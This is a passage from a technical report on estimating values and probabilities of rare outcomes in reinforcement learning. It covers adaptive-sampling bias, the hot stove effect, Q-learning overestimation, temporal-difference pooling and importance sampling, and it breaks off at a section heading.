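With pseudo-counts, the learner keeps trying the jackpot option for longer. Under the Beta(1, 999) prior from the previous section, ten tries without a win lower the estimated value only from 1 to 0.99, and it takes 1,000 to lower it to 0.5. About 37% of learners still go 1,000 tries without a win and are then ready to leave an option whose true value is 1.

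Denrell shows that Bayesian learners in general have unbiased estimates when their prior is correct and the estimates are averaged over all the options the prior allows. But most learners can still end up too pessimistic. In a simulation with normally distributed payoffs and a prior centred on zero, 57.7% finished with a negative estimate, although only half of the true means were negative. The average was still unbiased because the negative estimates were based on fewer observations and so tended to be less extreme.

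### The hot stove effect

Social scientists call this mechanism the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, hot or cold. Denrell and March introduced it in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) to explain why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change.

*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* (2023) summarizes the logic of Denrell and March's model. A decision maker repeatedly chooses between two alternatives with the same average payoff, one of them riskier, and avoids whatever has produced poor results. The riskier alternative produces very poor payoffs more often, and one of these is enough to make the decision maker stop choosing it. After that, no new experience can correct the impression, so the decision maker ends up avoiding risk without disliking it. Denrell and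 March found a similar bias against novel alternatives, and they found these biases in competitive selection as well as in learning. The bias shrinks if adaptation is slower, less precise or based on a less reliable memory, but these same changes make people more likely to persist with alternatives that really are poor.

Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tested people on a milder version of the jackpot problem. Each of 42 students chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points. The other gave 32 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2. The students saw only the payoff of the button they pressed, and they pressed the one with the higher average 22% of the time. Seventeen students pressed it ten times or fewer. Someone who presses it ten times has a 35% chance of never getting the 32 points.

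That result alone can't establish the hot stove effect, because people who rely on small samples would also neglect a rare gain. In another of Fujikawa's problems, the risky button gave 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Because the bad outcome was the rare one, relying on small samples should make this button attractive, while the hot stove effect should make people avoid it. The students chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev. Fujikawa concludes that the two tendencies are about equally important. That seems plausible, but it depends on a comparison between two fairly small groups of participants, and an outcome with probability 0.2 is not very rare.

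Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, Dittmar and Duchin found that managers who had worked at financially distressed firms later borrowed and invested less. These managers may have overreacted to one bad experience, but they may also have learned something true about debt.

Learning from other people can have the opposite effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* notes that people tend to study those who succeeded, and that risky ventures have larger successes than safe ones. Observers therefore see too few failures and take too many risks.

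### Stopping at a good moment and reporting the best option

Shin and colleagues say the title of the paper by Nie and colleagues misleads practitioners, because the paper's theorem applies only when the option and the stopping time are chosen beforehand. People often stop an experiment when the results look good and then report the winner. Both habits bias the average upwards.

Suppose an experimenter runs the jackpot option until its first win and then stops. The average is $1{,}000/N$, and by the formula for $\mathbb{E}[1/N]$ its expected value is about 6.9, although the true value is 1. A single stopping rule can also bias the averages of two options in opposite directions. In one of Shin and colleagues' simulations, an experimenter alternates between two options and stops once the first is far enough ahead, which biases the first option's average upward and the second's downward.

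Their general result uses a hypothetical table that lists in advance every return each option would ever give. A sampling rule is "optimistic" if raising one of an option's entries never makes the learner try that option less. A stopping rule is optimistic if raising an entry never makes the experiment end later, and a choosing rule is optimistic if raising an option's entry never makes the experimenter less likely to report that option. When only one of these rules depends on the data, optimistic sampling biases the average down, while optimistic stopping or choosing biases it up.

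When the data affect more than one of the choices of which option to try next, when to stop and which option to report, the net bias can be upwards or downwards. Under the lil'UCB rule, the average for an option is biased downwards if the option and the time are fixed in advance. But when experimenters use the rule to find the best option, they stop once one option's number of tries reaches a set multiple of the total for all the others, and report that option. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported average is always biased upwards.

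Choosing can cause a large bias without any adaptive sampling. Take 20 jackpot options and try each exactly 100 times. Every option has a true value of 1, and each of the 20 averages is unbiased. The chance of at least one win in the 2,000 episodes is

$$1 - 0.999^{2{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

A single win in 100 tries gives an average of 10, so the highest average is at least 10 in about 86% of data sets. Its expected value is about 9.6, although the option that has it is no better than the other 19. Nie and colleagues note that this effect doesn't contradict their theorem, because the option with the highest average differs between data sets.

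### Overestimation in Q-learning

Some learning algorithms take a maximum of this kind at every step. Q-learning, one of the standard methods of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

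The maximum tends to select actions whose errors happen to be positive. Even if every estimate is unbiased,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] \ge \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

because the maximum is at least as large as the estimate for any particular action. If all $K$ actions have a true value of 0 and independent errors from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln K}$.

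Suppose a state's actions are the 20 jackpot options, and each action's value is estimated by averaging 100 tries. Using the highest estimate as the state's value gives about 9.6 in expectation, even though the best action is worth only 1. Q-learning passes this error back to the states that lead to it.

Rare losses produce a smaller overestimate, but more reliably. If the 20 actions are copies of the risky option, at least one will almost certainly have no losses after 100 tries. The highest average is therefore 1 in nearly every data set, while the true value is −0.001.

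A learner that is still acting can correct some of this bias, because it tries overrated actions more often and their averages come down. With a rare loss, though, the correction doesn't begin until the loss occurs. A learner restricted to a log of past episodes can't collect the missing evidence.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates from separate data. One set selects the action and the other supplies its value. In the jackpot example, 50 tries of each option could select the winner and the other 50 could value it, which brings the expected estimate back to 1. But about 95% of the time, the winner's second set of 50 tries contains no win, so the usual estimate is zero. (If the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate the best one, because the first set may select the wrong action.)

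### What the corrections cost

Nie and colleagues compare three ways to correct the bias from adaptive sampling. The simplest is to run two episodes each time the rule picks an option, using one to guide later picks and the other only for the estimate. The average of the held-out episodes is unbiased but uses only half the data. The second method divides each return by the probability that the rule would pick that option, a case of the importance weighting covered later in this report. They propose a third method, which fits the values by maximum likelihood, conditional on the sequence of picks the learner made. This method requires knowing the exact rule and the family of distributions for the returns, and it needs some added noise in the picking.

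They tested the methods on two or five options with normally distributed returns, over 8 to 40 rounds. The errors below are percentages of the plain average's error under the same adaptive rule, so a figure above 100% means the correction increased the total error.

| Correction | Bias | Mean squared error, relative to the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out episodes | None in theory | 101–135% |
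| Weighting by picking probability (ε-greedy only) | None in theory | 244–399% |
| Conditional likelihood | 2–18% of the original remains | 40–99% |

Conditional likelihood appears clearly best here, but both it and the held-out method require changing how the learner collects data, so neither can correct the bias in an existing log. Normally distributed returns are also a favourable case, because even a few tries of an option give a rough idea of its value.

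The jackpot option is much harder to estimate. If each learner runs a held-out episode alongside every episode that guides what it tries next, the held-out averages have a mean of exactly 1, the correct value, but about 98% of learners still get an estimate of zero.

To find a win, a learner has to keep trying an option that looks worthless. With two options and ε set to 0.1, the ε-greedy rule tries each option in at least 5% of episodes. A learner that has dismissed the jackpot option will then wait 20,000 episodes on average for the first win. When the choice is between the risky option and the safe one, a learner using the same rule loses about 0.025 in reward per episode for as long as it keeps exploring, even after it has correctly ranked the safe option first.

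## Temporal-difference estimates: learning from the steps on the way to a rare outcome

Most of the estimators described so far use only the return at the end of an episode, but the steps along the way also carry information. Cars usually skid before they crash, and most skids don't end in a crash, so a log with a single crash may contain twenty skids that are also evidence about crashes. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses such steps by estimating a state's value from the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It can therefore learn from episodes that never reached the rare outcome and from episodes that haven't finished.

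### From the Bellman equation to an estimate

The return from step $t$ onwards is the reward at that step plus the discounted return from the next step, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Now average over everything that could follow state $s$. Suppose that what happens after the next state $s'$ depends only on $s'$, and not on how the system got there. This is the Markov property, and it makes the average of $G_{t+1}$ equal to $V(s')$. The result is the Bellman equation:

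$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,r + \gamma V(s') \mid s\,]$$

The direct average makes no use of this equation, while TD takes its estimates from it. The batch version replaces the expectation with an average over all the observed steps out of $s$. That gives one linear equation per state, and the learner solves them together. The online version makes a small correction after every step instead:

$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\,\big]$$

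$\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one that includes one more step of real experience. If a car skids, the estimate for the moment before the skid drops immediately, whether or not a crash follows.

Richard Sutton proposed the method in 1988. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), he tested it on a random walk over five states, where it converged faster than the direct average and with less data. The method introduces some bias, because the newer estimate relies on $\hat V(s')$, which may be wrong. The bias shrinks as the estimates improve, and Murphy notes that when the learner keeps a separate value for each state, online TD converges to the correct values under suitable conditions. The batch version is easier to analyse, because its accuracy depends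 only on the data and not on how many corrections the learner has made.

### A near miss on the way to the loss

The risky option from earlier sections reached its loss in a single step. Now put a near miss in between. The start leads to a near miss with probability 0.02, and a near miss leads to the loss of 1,000 with probability 0.05. Every other episode returns 1. Working backwards with the Bellman equation,

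$$V(\text{near miss}) = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1{,}000) = -49.05$$

$$V(\text{start}) = 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-49.05) = -0.001$$

The loss still has probability $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$, and the option is worth the same as before.

Suppose a learner runs 1,000 episodes and sees $m$ near misses, $k$ of which end in the loss. Batch TD estimates the chance of a near miss as $m/1{,}000$ and the chance that a near miss ends badly as $k/m$. Its estimate for the start is the product,

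$$\frac{m}{1{,}000} \times \frac{k}{m} = \frac{k}{1{,}000}$$

which is exactly the direct average. The near misses cancel out, and the relative error is still about 100%. Recording the intermediate steps gains nothing here, because every near miss in the data came from the one start.

Things change when other starts lead to the same place. Imagine 50 road junctions where a car might begin to skid, each with the same probabilities and 1,000 episodes. Each junction still has only about 20 near misses of its own, but the learner can now estimate what follows a near miss from about 1,000 of them, including about 50 losses. When two independent estimates are multiplied and their errors are fairly small, the squared relative errors add:

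$$\frac{1-0.02}{1{,}000 \times 0.02} + \frac{1-0.05}{1{,}000 \times 0.05} = 0.049 + 0.019 = 0.068$$

The relative error is the square root, about 26%. With a single start, the second term would be $0.95/(20 \times 0.05) = 0.95$, for a total of 0.999.

The direct average would need about 14,700 episodes from each junction to do as well. After 1,000 episodes, it wrongly ranks the risky option above the safe 0.5 about 37% of the time, compared with about 1% for pooled TD. But even infinitely many other junctions wouldn't remove the first term, because their data can't be used to estimate how often this junction leads to a near miss. The relative error can't fall below about 22% without more episodes from the junction itself.

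### Measuring how much is pooled

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, turned this reasoning into a general formula. Their opening example has the same structure as the near-miss problem, but the rare outcome is a sale instead of a loss. A company is choosing between 100 designs for a web page. Each visitor sees a random design, a few click through to the checkout page, and a few of those buy. The direct average counts buyers separately for each design. TD multiplies each design's click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 designs.

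The formula starts by asking how much of the traffic through a later state $s'$ came by way of $s$. Let $N(s')$ be the number of visits to $s'$ in an episode and $N(s \to s')$ the number of those that come after a visit to $s$. The coupling coefficient is

$$C(s,s') = \frac{\mathbb{E}[N(s \to s')]}{\mathbb{E}[N(s')]}$$

The inverse trajectory pooling coefficient is a weighted average of these over the states $s'$ that an episode from $s$ may visit, including $s$ itself:

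$$C(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\,C(s,s'), \qquad \mu_s(s') \propto \mathbb{E}[N(s') \mid S_0 = s] \times \text{Var}\big[r + V(S_{\text{next}}) \mid s'\big]$$

where $S_0$ is the first state of the episode and $S_{\text{next}}$ is the state after $s'$. The weight $\mu_s(s')$ is large if episodes from $s$ often pass through $s'$ and if a lot of the uncertainty about the return is settled there. Cheikhi and Russo prove that as the number of episodes grows, the mean squared error of batch TD divided by that of the direct average approaches $C(s)$. A coefficient of 1 means TD has no advantage, and a coefficient near 0 means an enormous one.

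For a junction in the near-miss example, only two states carry any weight. Counting a loss as 1 and anything else as 0, the junction has one visit per episode and a one-step variance of $0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.05^2 = 0.000049$. The near miss has 0.02 visits per episode and a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, so its product is 0.00095. About 95% of the weight therefore falls on the near miss, where only one visit in 50 came from this junction, and

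$$C(\text{junction}) = 0.049 \times 1 + 0.951 \times \tfrac{1}{50} = 0.068$$

This matches the earlier calculation and also shows why a shared state needs to come before most of the uncertainty is settled. In one of Cheikhi and Russo's experiments, 20-step episodes follow separate paths that merge after a set number of steps. TD's advantage shrinks as the paths merge later, and if they meet only at the end, the two methods give identical estimates.

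Their largest gains came from a layered chain. Each layer has five states, each step moves to a random state in the next layer, and every step gives a noisy reward. With 120 steps and 2,000 episodes, TD's mean squared error for the value of a first-layer state was about five times smaller than the direct average's, so its typical error was only about 2.2 times smaller. The coefficient predicts roughly this fivefold reduction in mean squared error if the five starting states are equally common, because four fifths of the visits to any later state then come from episodes that began in a different starting state. Nothing in this experiment is rare, so it shows the effect of pooling but not how well TD works when outcomes are rare.

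### Comparing two states

The gain from TD was much larger when Cheikhi and Russo estimated the difference in value between two first-layer states. TD's mean squared error was up to 100 times smaller than the direct average's. The direct average's error grew in proportion to the number of steps, while TD's stayed flat.

The explanation is that TD uses one shared estimate for any state that both sets of episodes reach. If that estimate is too high, it raises both values, and the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Only what happens before the paths cross affects the comparison. Cheikhi and Russo define the crossing time $H(s,s')$ as the expected number of steps until an episode from $s$ and one from $s'$ have visited a common state, when the two are paired up as favourably as possible. With $n$ episodes in total, they prove that the mean squared error of the estimated difference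 is, for large $n$, at most

$$\frac{2\,\sigma_{\max}^2\,H(s,s')}{n\,\min(P_s, P_{s'})}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the largest one-step variance of any state and $P_s$ is the chance that an episode visits $s$. The length of the episode does not appear.

This matters a lot for rare losses, because a learner choosing between options often only needs to rank them. Take two junctions whose near-miss rates are 0.02 and 0.03, with 1,000 episodes each. The learner multiplies both rates by the same estimate of how often near misses end in a loss, so that estimate can't change which junction looks safer, as long as the pooled data contain at least one loss. The ranking depends on comparing about 20 near misses with about 30, and it will be right about 91% of the time. The direct average compares about one loss with about 1.5. It ranks the junctions correctly about 49% of the time, ranks them wrongly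 25% of the time and produces a tie otherwise.

### Very rare outcomes at the end of a long chain

A single near miss lowers the relative error by a useful but limited amount. The gain can be very large if there are many intermediate steps and none of them is very improbable.

Suppose a system starts on the bottom step of a ten-step staircase. From each step it climbs to the next with probability 0.1, and otherwise the episode ends. Getting past the tenth step earns 1, so the value from the bottom is $10^{-10}$. An experimenter who can place the system on any step watches 1,000 single moves from each. About 100 of the moves from each step are climbs, so each estimated climbing probability has a squared relative error of about $0.9/100 = 0.009$. TD multiplies the ten estimates, so their squared relative errors add up to about 0.09, which is a relative error of 30%. This takes 10,000 moves,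 whereas the direct average would need about 110 billion episodes from the bottom for the same accuracy. Each further step would multiply the number of episodes by ten, while the number of moves TD needs grows only with the square of the number of steps.

Cheng and Weare proved that something similar holds for a broad class of systems. They consider a system that moves at random among $n$ states. The episode continues while the system is in a set of states $D$ and ends when it leaves, and the rewards are never negative. They write $u(i)$ for the value from state $i$. The data are $M$ short segments, each recording up to $\tau$ moves from some starting state in $D$. They call $\tau$ the lag time. (In their notation, which the rest of this discussion follows, $n$ counts states and no longer episodes.)

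Their estimator, least-squares TD, is the batch method applied to these segments. Let $\tilde S^t(i,j)$ be the share of segments from $i$ that are in state $j$ after $t$ moves, with a segment staying where it is once the episode ends. The estimates $\tilde u$ solve

$$\tilde u(i) = \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\sum_{j \in D} \tilde S^t(i,j)\,R(j) + \sum_{j} \tilde S^\tau(i,j)\,\tilde u(j) \qquad \text{for } i \in D$$

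where $R(j)$ is the reward in state $j$, and $\tilde u(j) = R(j)$ for states outside $D$. In words, the value of a state is the average reward over the next $\tau$ moves plus the average estimated value of wherever the segments finished. With $\tau = 1$ this is ordinary batch TD. If $\tau$ is long enough for every segment to run to the end of its episode, it becomes the direct average.

Cheng and Weare argue that the standard worst-case objection to short segments is much too pessimistic. In the worst case, when a typical episode is far longer than a segment, small errors in the estimated probabilities grow by a factor proportional to the episode's length divided by $\tau$. Far more segments are then necessary, so making them shorter does not reduce the total amount of data needed. But that worst case allows arbitrary errors, whereas the errors here come from counting how often each transition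 occurs, and a count-based estimate of an improbable transition has a small absolute error.

Their main theorem says that for large $M$, the estimate $\tilde u(i)$ is approximately normally distributed around the true value with variance $\sigma_i^2/M$, and that

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{u(i)^2} \le \sum_{k \in D}\frac{1}{\mu(k)}\sum_{\ell \ne k} \frac{S^1(k,\ell) + \dots + S^\tau(k,\ell)}{Q^\tau(k,\ell)^2}$$

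The bound has three ingredients:

- $\mu(k)$ is the share of segments that start in state $k$. A state from which few segments start makes the bound large.
- $S^t(k,\ell)$ is the true probability of being in $\ell$ exactly $t$ moves after $k$.
- $Q^\tau(k,\ell)$ is the probability of getting from $k$ to $\ell$ by any route, checking the position every $\tau$ moves, before returning to $k$ or ending the episode elsewhere.

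The right-hand side depends on whether there is a reasonably likely route between states that the system can move between. It doesn't include the value itself or the length of an episode. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and the system jumps directly from $k$ to $\ell$ with probability 0.01. If that is the only route, $Q$ is also 0.01 and the ratio is $0.01/0.01^2 = 100$. If the system gets from $k$ to $\ell$ by any route half of the time, the ratio is only $0.01/0.5^2 = 0.04$. A poor estimate of the direct jump then does little harm, because most trips from $k$ to $\ell$ take another route.

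The bound also shows that TD can't help when a rare outcome comes without warning. In the original risky option, the start leads straight to the loss with probability 0.001, and there is no other route to it. The bound is about 1,001, and the true relative variance is 999, the same as the direct average's.

### Why the data requirement grows no faster than n³

To compare systems of different sizes, Cheng and Weare add three assumptions, whose constants must not change as the number of states $n$ grows.

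1. **Every state in $D$ gets a fair share of the starts.** For some $\alpha > 0$, $\mu(i) \ge \alpha/n$.
2. **Likely moves connect the states.** Draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$ whenever the system gets from one to the other in $\tau$ moves with probability at least $c$. It must be possible to follow arrows from any state in $D$ to any other state, including the endings.
3. **Long jumps are very improbable.** Let $d(i,j)$ be the number of arrows on the shortest path. Then $S^t(i,j) \le C e^{-\beta d(i,j)^2}$ for every $t$ up to $\tau$.

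The proof is short. By the second assumption, the system can follow the shortest path from $k$ to $\ell$, which has probability at least $c$ for each arrow, so $Q^\tau(k,\ell) \ge c^{\,d(k,\ell)}$. Putting all three assumptions into the bound makes each term at most

$$\frac{C\tau n}{\alpha}\,\exp\!\big(-\beta d^2 + 2d\,|\ln c|\big)$$

The exponent is a parabola in $d$ whose highest point is $(\ln c)^2/\beta$, however large the system is. There are at most $n^2$ pairs of states, and each term has a factor of $n$, so

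$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{u(i)^2} \le \frac{C\tau}{\alpha}\,e^{(\ln c)^2/\beta}\,n^3$$

The number of segments TD needs for a given relative error therefore grows no faster than $n^3$, while the number the direct average needs can grow exponentially over the same range of systems. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. TD still works well on the staircase, which violates the second assumption because the system never climbs down.

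Cheng and Weare tested this on chains of 20, 40 and 80 states, where each step moves to a neighbouring state or stays put. Each chain tends to linger near both ends and in the middle, and rarely crosses the stretches in between. They estimated the average time to reach either end and the probability of reaching the far end before the near one. For a chain that starts in the state next to the near end, their formula gives that probability as about 1 in 120 with 20 states, 1 in 4,200 with 40, and 1 in 3.6 million with 80.

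In the experiments, TD received $10n^3$ single moves, starting equally often from every state in $D$, and each experiment was repeated 30,000 times. The relative mean squared error agreed closely with the theory, and the relative variance grew more slowly than $n^3$, as the theorem predicts for this chain. The chain moves only between neighbouring states, so the bound sums over about $2n$ pairs of states instead of $n^2$ and comes to roughly $15n^2$. With 80 states and 5.12 million moves, it gives a relative error of at most about 13% for every state at once. The direct average would need about 200 million complete episodes from the state next to the near end to match that accuracy for that state alone.

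The contrast is even greater for the average time to reach an end. With 80 states, a system that starts near the middle takes about 24 million moves on average, so an average episode is more than four times as long as the entire data set TD used to estimate the times for all the states.

The lag time also matters. Cheng and Weare slowed the 40-state chain by cutting the chance of each move to a fifth. With $\tau = 1$, most segments then ended where they began, so they contained little information. With very long segments, TD lost its advantage because its estimate approaches the direct average. A lag of about 30 moves worked best.

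Finding the best lag is harder in practice, because the true answer is unknown. *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate* (2025), which uses short segments to estimate the same kind of probability in molecular simulations, notes that even the error is hard to measure. Long runs can serve as a check because they show which end the system eventually reached. Short segments stop too early for that, so the paper instead uses an approximation that compares the fit at two different lags.

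### The data have to include steps near the outcome

All these results depend on where the segments start. On the staircase, the experimenter placed the system on every step. If all 10,000 episodes began at the bottom, only about one would reach the fifth step, and TD would have no data on most of the climb.

Cheng and Weare ran this test on their own estimator. They drew the starting states from the chain's natural distribution, which is the share of time it would spend in each state if left to run, and kept everything else the same. The errors now grew exponentially with the number of states. With 80 states, the estimator usually failed outright. On average, only one or two of the 5.12 million segments started in each of the least-visited states, so at least one state usually had none, and the equations then had no unique solution. When the starts were spread evenly, every state had about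 65,000.

The $n^3$ guarantee applies when an experimenter can deliberately put the system into the last states before a failure, which usually requires a simulator or a test track. It doesn't cover logs of normal operation, which have roughly the natural distribution, with plenty of data on routine states and almost none on those last steps. An experimenter can also steer simulated runs towards the rare region, as Du (2026) does in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* by using the estimated probabilities themselves.

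The theorem is also about large samples. In the near-miss example, if no near miss in the data has ended in a loss, TD estimates the chance of a loss as zero, just as the direct average does. TD gives a zero estimate less often, because a loss from any of the 50 junctions is enough to prevent one.

### What the state has to record

Pooling assumes that a near miss is equally dangerous wherever it came from. Cheikhi and Russo point out that this assumption can fail in their own web-page example. If a misleading design sends people with no intention of buying to the checkout, the purchase rate there depends on the design, and TD has a bias that more data won't remove.

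Suppose 25 of the 50 junctions have wet roads, where 9% of near misses end in a loss, and the other 25 have dry roads, where 1% do. The average is still 5%. The true chance of a loss is 0.0018 per episode at a wet junction and 0.0002 at a dry one, but a learner that pools all the near misses estimates about 0.001 for both.

Recording more in the state can remedy this, but if the state records which junction the car came from, no two junctions share a state any more, and TD becomes the direct average. Cheikhi and Russo make the same point about a checkout state that includes the page design. The table compares three ways of describing a near miss, with 1,000 episodes per junction. It gives root mean squared errors, which include bias, as a percentage of the true value.

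| What the state records after a near miss | Error at wet junctions | Error at dry junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it was a near miss | 47% | 420% |
| Whether the road was wet or dry | 26% | 50% |
| Which junction it came from | 75% | 224% |

Recording the road surface is clearly best, because it captures the one difference that matters and still pools data from 25 junctions. At wet junctions, the biased estimate beats the direct average after 1,000 episodes, because those episodes contain fewer than two losses on average, which makes the direct average extremely noisy. As episodes accumulate, the direct average's error shrinks while the bias stays, so the direct average becomes more accurate after about 2,700 episodes per wet junction and about 200 per dry junction.

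Someone has to suspect that the road surface matters before they can check it. If the data were grouped by surface, they would show about 45 losses in 500 near misses on wet roads and about five in 500 on dry ones, an obvious difference. Each junction on its own has only about 20 near misses and one loss, so no test could reliably tell the junctions apart. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learner should work out from the data what to record.

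### Online updates and neural networks

Most of this theory is about batch TD, which solves all its equations exactly. Online TD can need far more computation to reach the same answer. An idealised version would know every transition probability and update all the states at once, starting from estimates of zero. After $k$ rounds, each estimate would equal the expected reward from the next $k$ steps. If reaching the outcome typically takes 24 million moves, as in the 80-state chain, the estimates would still be far too low after a million rounds. Cheng and Weare therefore expect online TD to converge very slowly on rare events, even where batch TD needs little data.

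*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) examines the noise in repeated updates. In their main setting, the learner collects a fixed number of new segments from every state in each round, then updates all the values using the previous round's estimates. Pan and Schölkopf prove that the long-run variance is never higher than that of a direct average over the same number of complete episodes per state. The two variances can be equal when every segment from a state ends in the same next state, because the learner then averages many copies of one noisy estimate and the noise doesn't cancel.

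They demonstrated this on a loop of eight states. When every move led to the next state for certain, TD's error settled at the same level as the direct average's, however long the segments were. When they gave the system a 25% chance of staying put at each move, TD's error fell, because the added randomness spread the segments over different states, whose errors partly cancelled. Pan and Schölkopf haven't shown that their bound holds when the data come from one continuous run, as they do in most real systems.

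They also analyse a refinement, Direct Advantage Estimation, which estimates how much each chosen action raised or lowered the return and subtracts that effect. This removes noise from the system's own random choices, but not noise from the environment. It could help a system that rarely picks a disastrous action, but it would not help with the risky option, where the loss depends only on chance.

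Everything above also assumes a separate estimate for each state. Large systems have far too many states for that, so they use a neural network, which estimates values for states it has never seen based on their similarity to others. Cheng and Weare leave this case to future work. A network pools data even between states that never share a successor, which could help or hurt. If it treats a harmless wobble and the start of a skid as similar, it will give them similar values, even though the difference between them is what matters.

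Rare outcomes also make neural networks harder to train. Networks usually learn from small random batches of data, and *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories* (2025) points out that most batches contain few or no rare events, so the resulting corrections carry little information. For an outcome with probability 0.001, a batch of 256 episodes has a 77% chance of containing none. The paper's method uses no neural network and fits to the whole recorded history in every round.

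Theory for networks has advanced but doesn't yet cover rare outcomes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, prove that a network with one hidden layer can learn useful features by TD even while the later estimates it learns from are still inaccurate. This is encouraging because information about a rare outcome has to travel back through many imperfect estimates. But in the family of problems they construct, each move leads to an almost uniformly random state, and every region is always at least half as likely as it would be under a uniform draw, so a learner visits all of them regularly. The proof therefore doesn't cover the case where least-squares TD failed at 80 states, in which the states just before the outcome hardly appear in the data.

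## Sampling rare outcomes more often and correcting with weights

An experimenter with a simulator can use importance sampling, which means making a rare outcome happen more often and then weighting the results to correct for it. For example, a flight simulator can start an engine fire on every second flight, which produces hundreds of fires within a day. The plain average over those flights would badly misrepresent ordinary flying, but the experimenter knows how much more common fires are in the simulator than in reality, and can correct the average by counting each one as a small fraction of a fire.

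### Why weighting leaves the average unbiased

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of episode $x$ under real conditions and $q(x)$ its probability under the conditions the experimenter samples from. The importance weight is the ratio of the two, and the estimate is the average of the weighted returns:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,G(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim q$$

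The proof that this is unbiased takes one line, because $q$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w\,G] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,G(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,G(x) = V$$

The cancellation works only for episodes with $q(x) > 0$. An episode that matters in reality but can never appear in the sample is missing from the sum, and weighting cannot correct for this.

Suppose an event has probability 0.001 and the simulator raises it to 0.5. Each occurrence then has weight $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. In 1,000 episodes the event happens about 500 times, so the weights sum to about 1 and the estimated probability is about 0.001. A single weighted observation is 0.002 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.001, equal to the probability being estimated. The relative error is therefore 100% for one episode and about 3% for 1,000. The direct average has a relative error of about 100% after 1,000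 episodes and takes about a million to reach 3%.

In general, if the experimenter raises the event's probability to $q$, the relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{nq}}$$

The true probability doesn't appear, so a one-in-a-million event would be just as easy.

This method also makes the value of the risky option, with its rare loss of 1,000, easier to estimate. When the probability of the loss is raised to 0.5, an ordinary return counts as 1.998 after weighting and a loss as −2. After 100 episodes, the weighted average puts the risky option above the safe option's value of 0.5 about 0.6% of the time, compared with 90% for the direct average.

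These examples are somewhat circular, since the weight of 0.002 requires knowing the probability that the experimenter set out to estimate. In practice, the experimenter knows the probability of a cause but not how often the outcome follows from it. Suppose a strong gust hits a robot in one episode out of 1,000, and nobody knows how often the robot then falls. If it falls 30% of the time, the chance of a fall is 0.0003 per episode. Raising the chance of a gust to 0.5 gives about 150 falls in 1,000 episodes and a relative error of about 8%. A direct average over 1,000 episodes would usually contain no falls.

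### The ideal sampling distribution

Some ways of making failures common are much better than others. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the standard formula for the best one. If $\mu$ is the failure probability, sample only failures, and in proportion to how often each occurs in reality:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\mu} \quad \text{if } x \text{ is a failure, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

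Every sampled episode is then a failure with weight $p(x)/q^*(x) = \mu$, so the estimate is exact after one episode and has zero variance. But computing that weight requires already knowing $\mu$, and sampling from $q^*$ requires knowing which episodes fail.

The formula is still useful as a target. It favours the most probable failures over the most severe ones, unlike a search for worst cases. To estimate a value, the equivalent is to sample each episode in proportion to $p(x)\,|G(x)|$. For the risky option, the ordinary return contributes $0.999 \times 1$ and the loss $0.001 \times 1{,}000$, so the best probability of sampling the loss is $1/1.999$, or about one half. The variance doesn't fall to zero here, because the gain and the loss still have opposite signs after weighting.

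### Missing one kind of failure

Suppose a system can fail in two ways, A and B, each with probability 0.0005, so the total failure probability is 0.001. An experimenter who knows about A chooses a sampling distribution in which A has probability 0.5 and B happens once in a million episodes. The estimate is technically unbiased because B's probability is still above zero.

In 1,000 episodes there will almost certainly be about 500 type A failures and no type B failures. The estimate is then 0.0005, half the true value, with a standard error of about 0.000016, so the true value is more than 30 standard errors away. One experimenter in 1,000 sees a type B failure. Its weight is $0.0005/0.000001 = 500$, which raises that experimenter's estimate to about 0.5, or 500 times too high. The mean of the estimates over all experimenters is correct, but no individual estimate is close to the true value.

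The collapse is hard to notice because the sample contains plenty of failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which samples the outputs of language models, warns of the same collapse.

One precaution, called defensive importance sampling, is to draw half of the episodes from the real conditions and use the average of the two distributions in the denominator of each weight. No weight can then exceed 2, so a B failure can't ruin the estimate. This does little to help find B failures, though, because only about 500 episodes come from the real conditions, and there is a 78% chance that they contain none.

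### Learning how often to trigger the event

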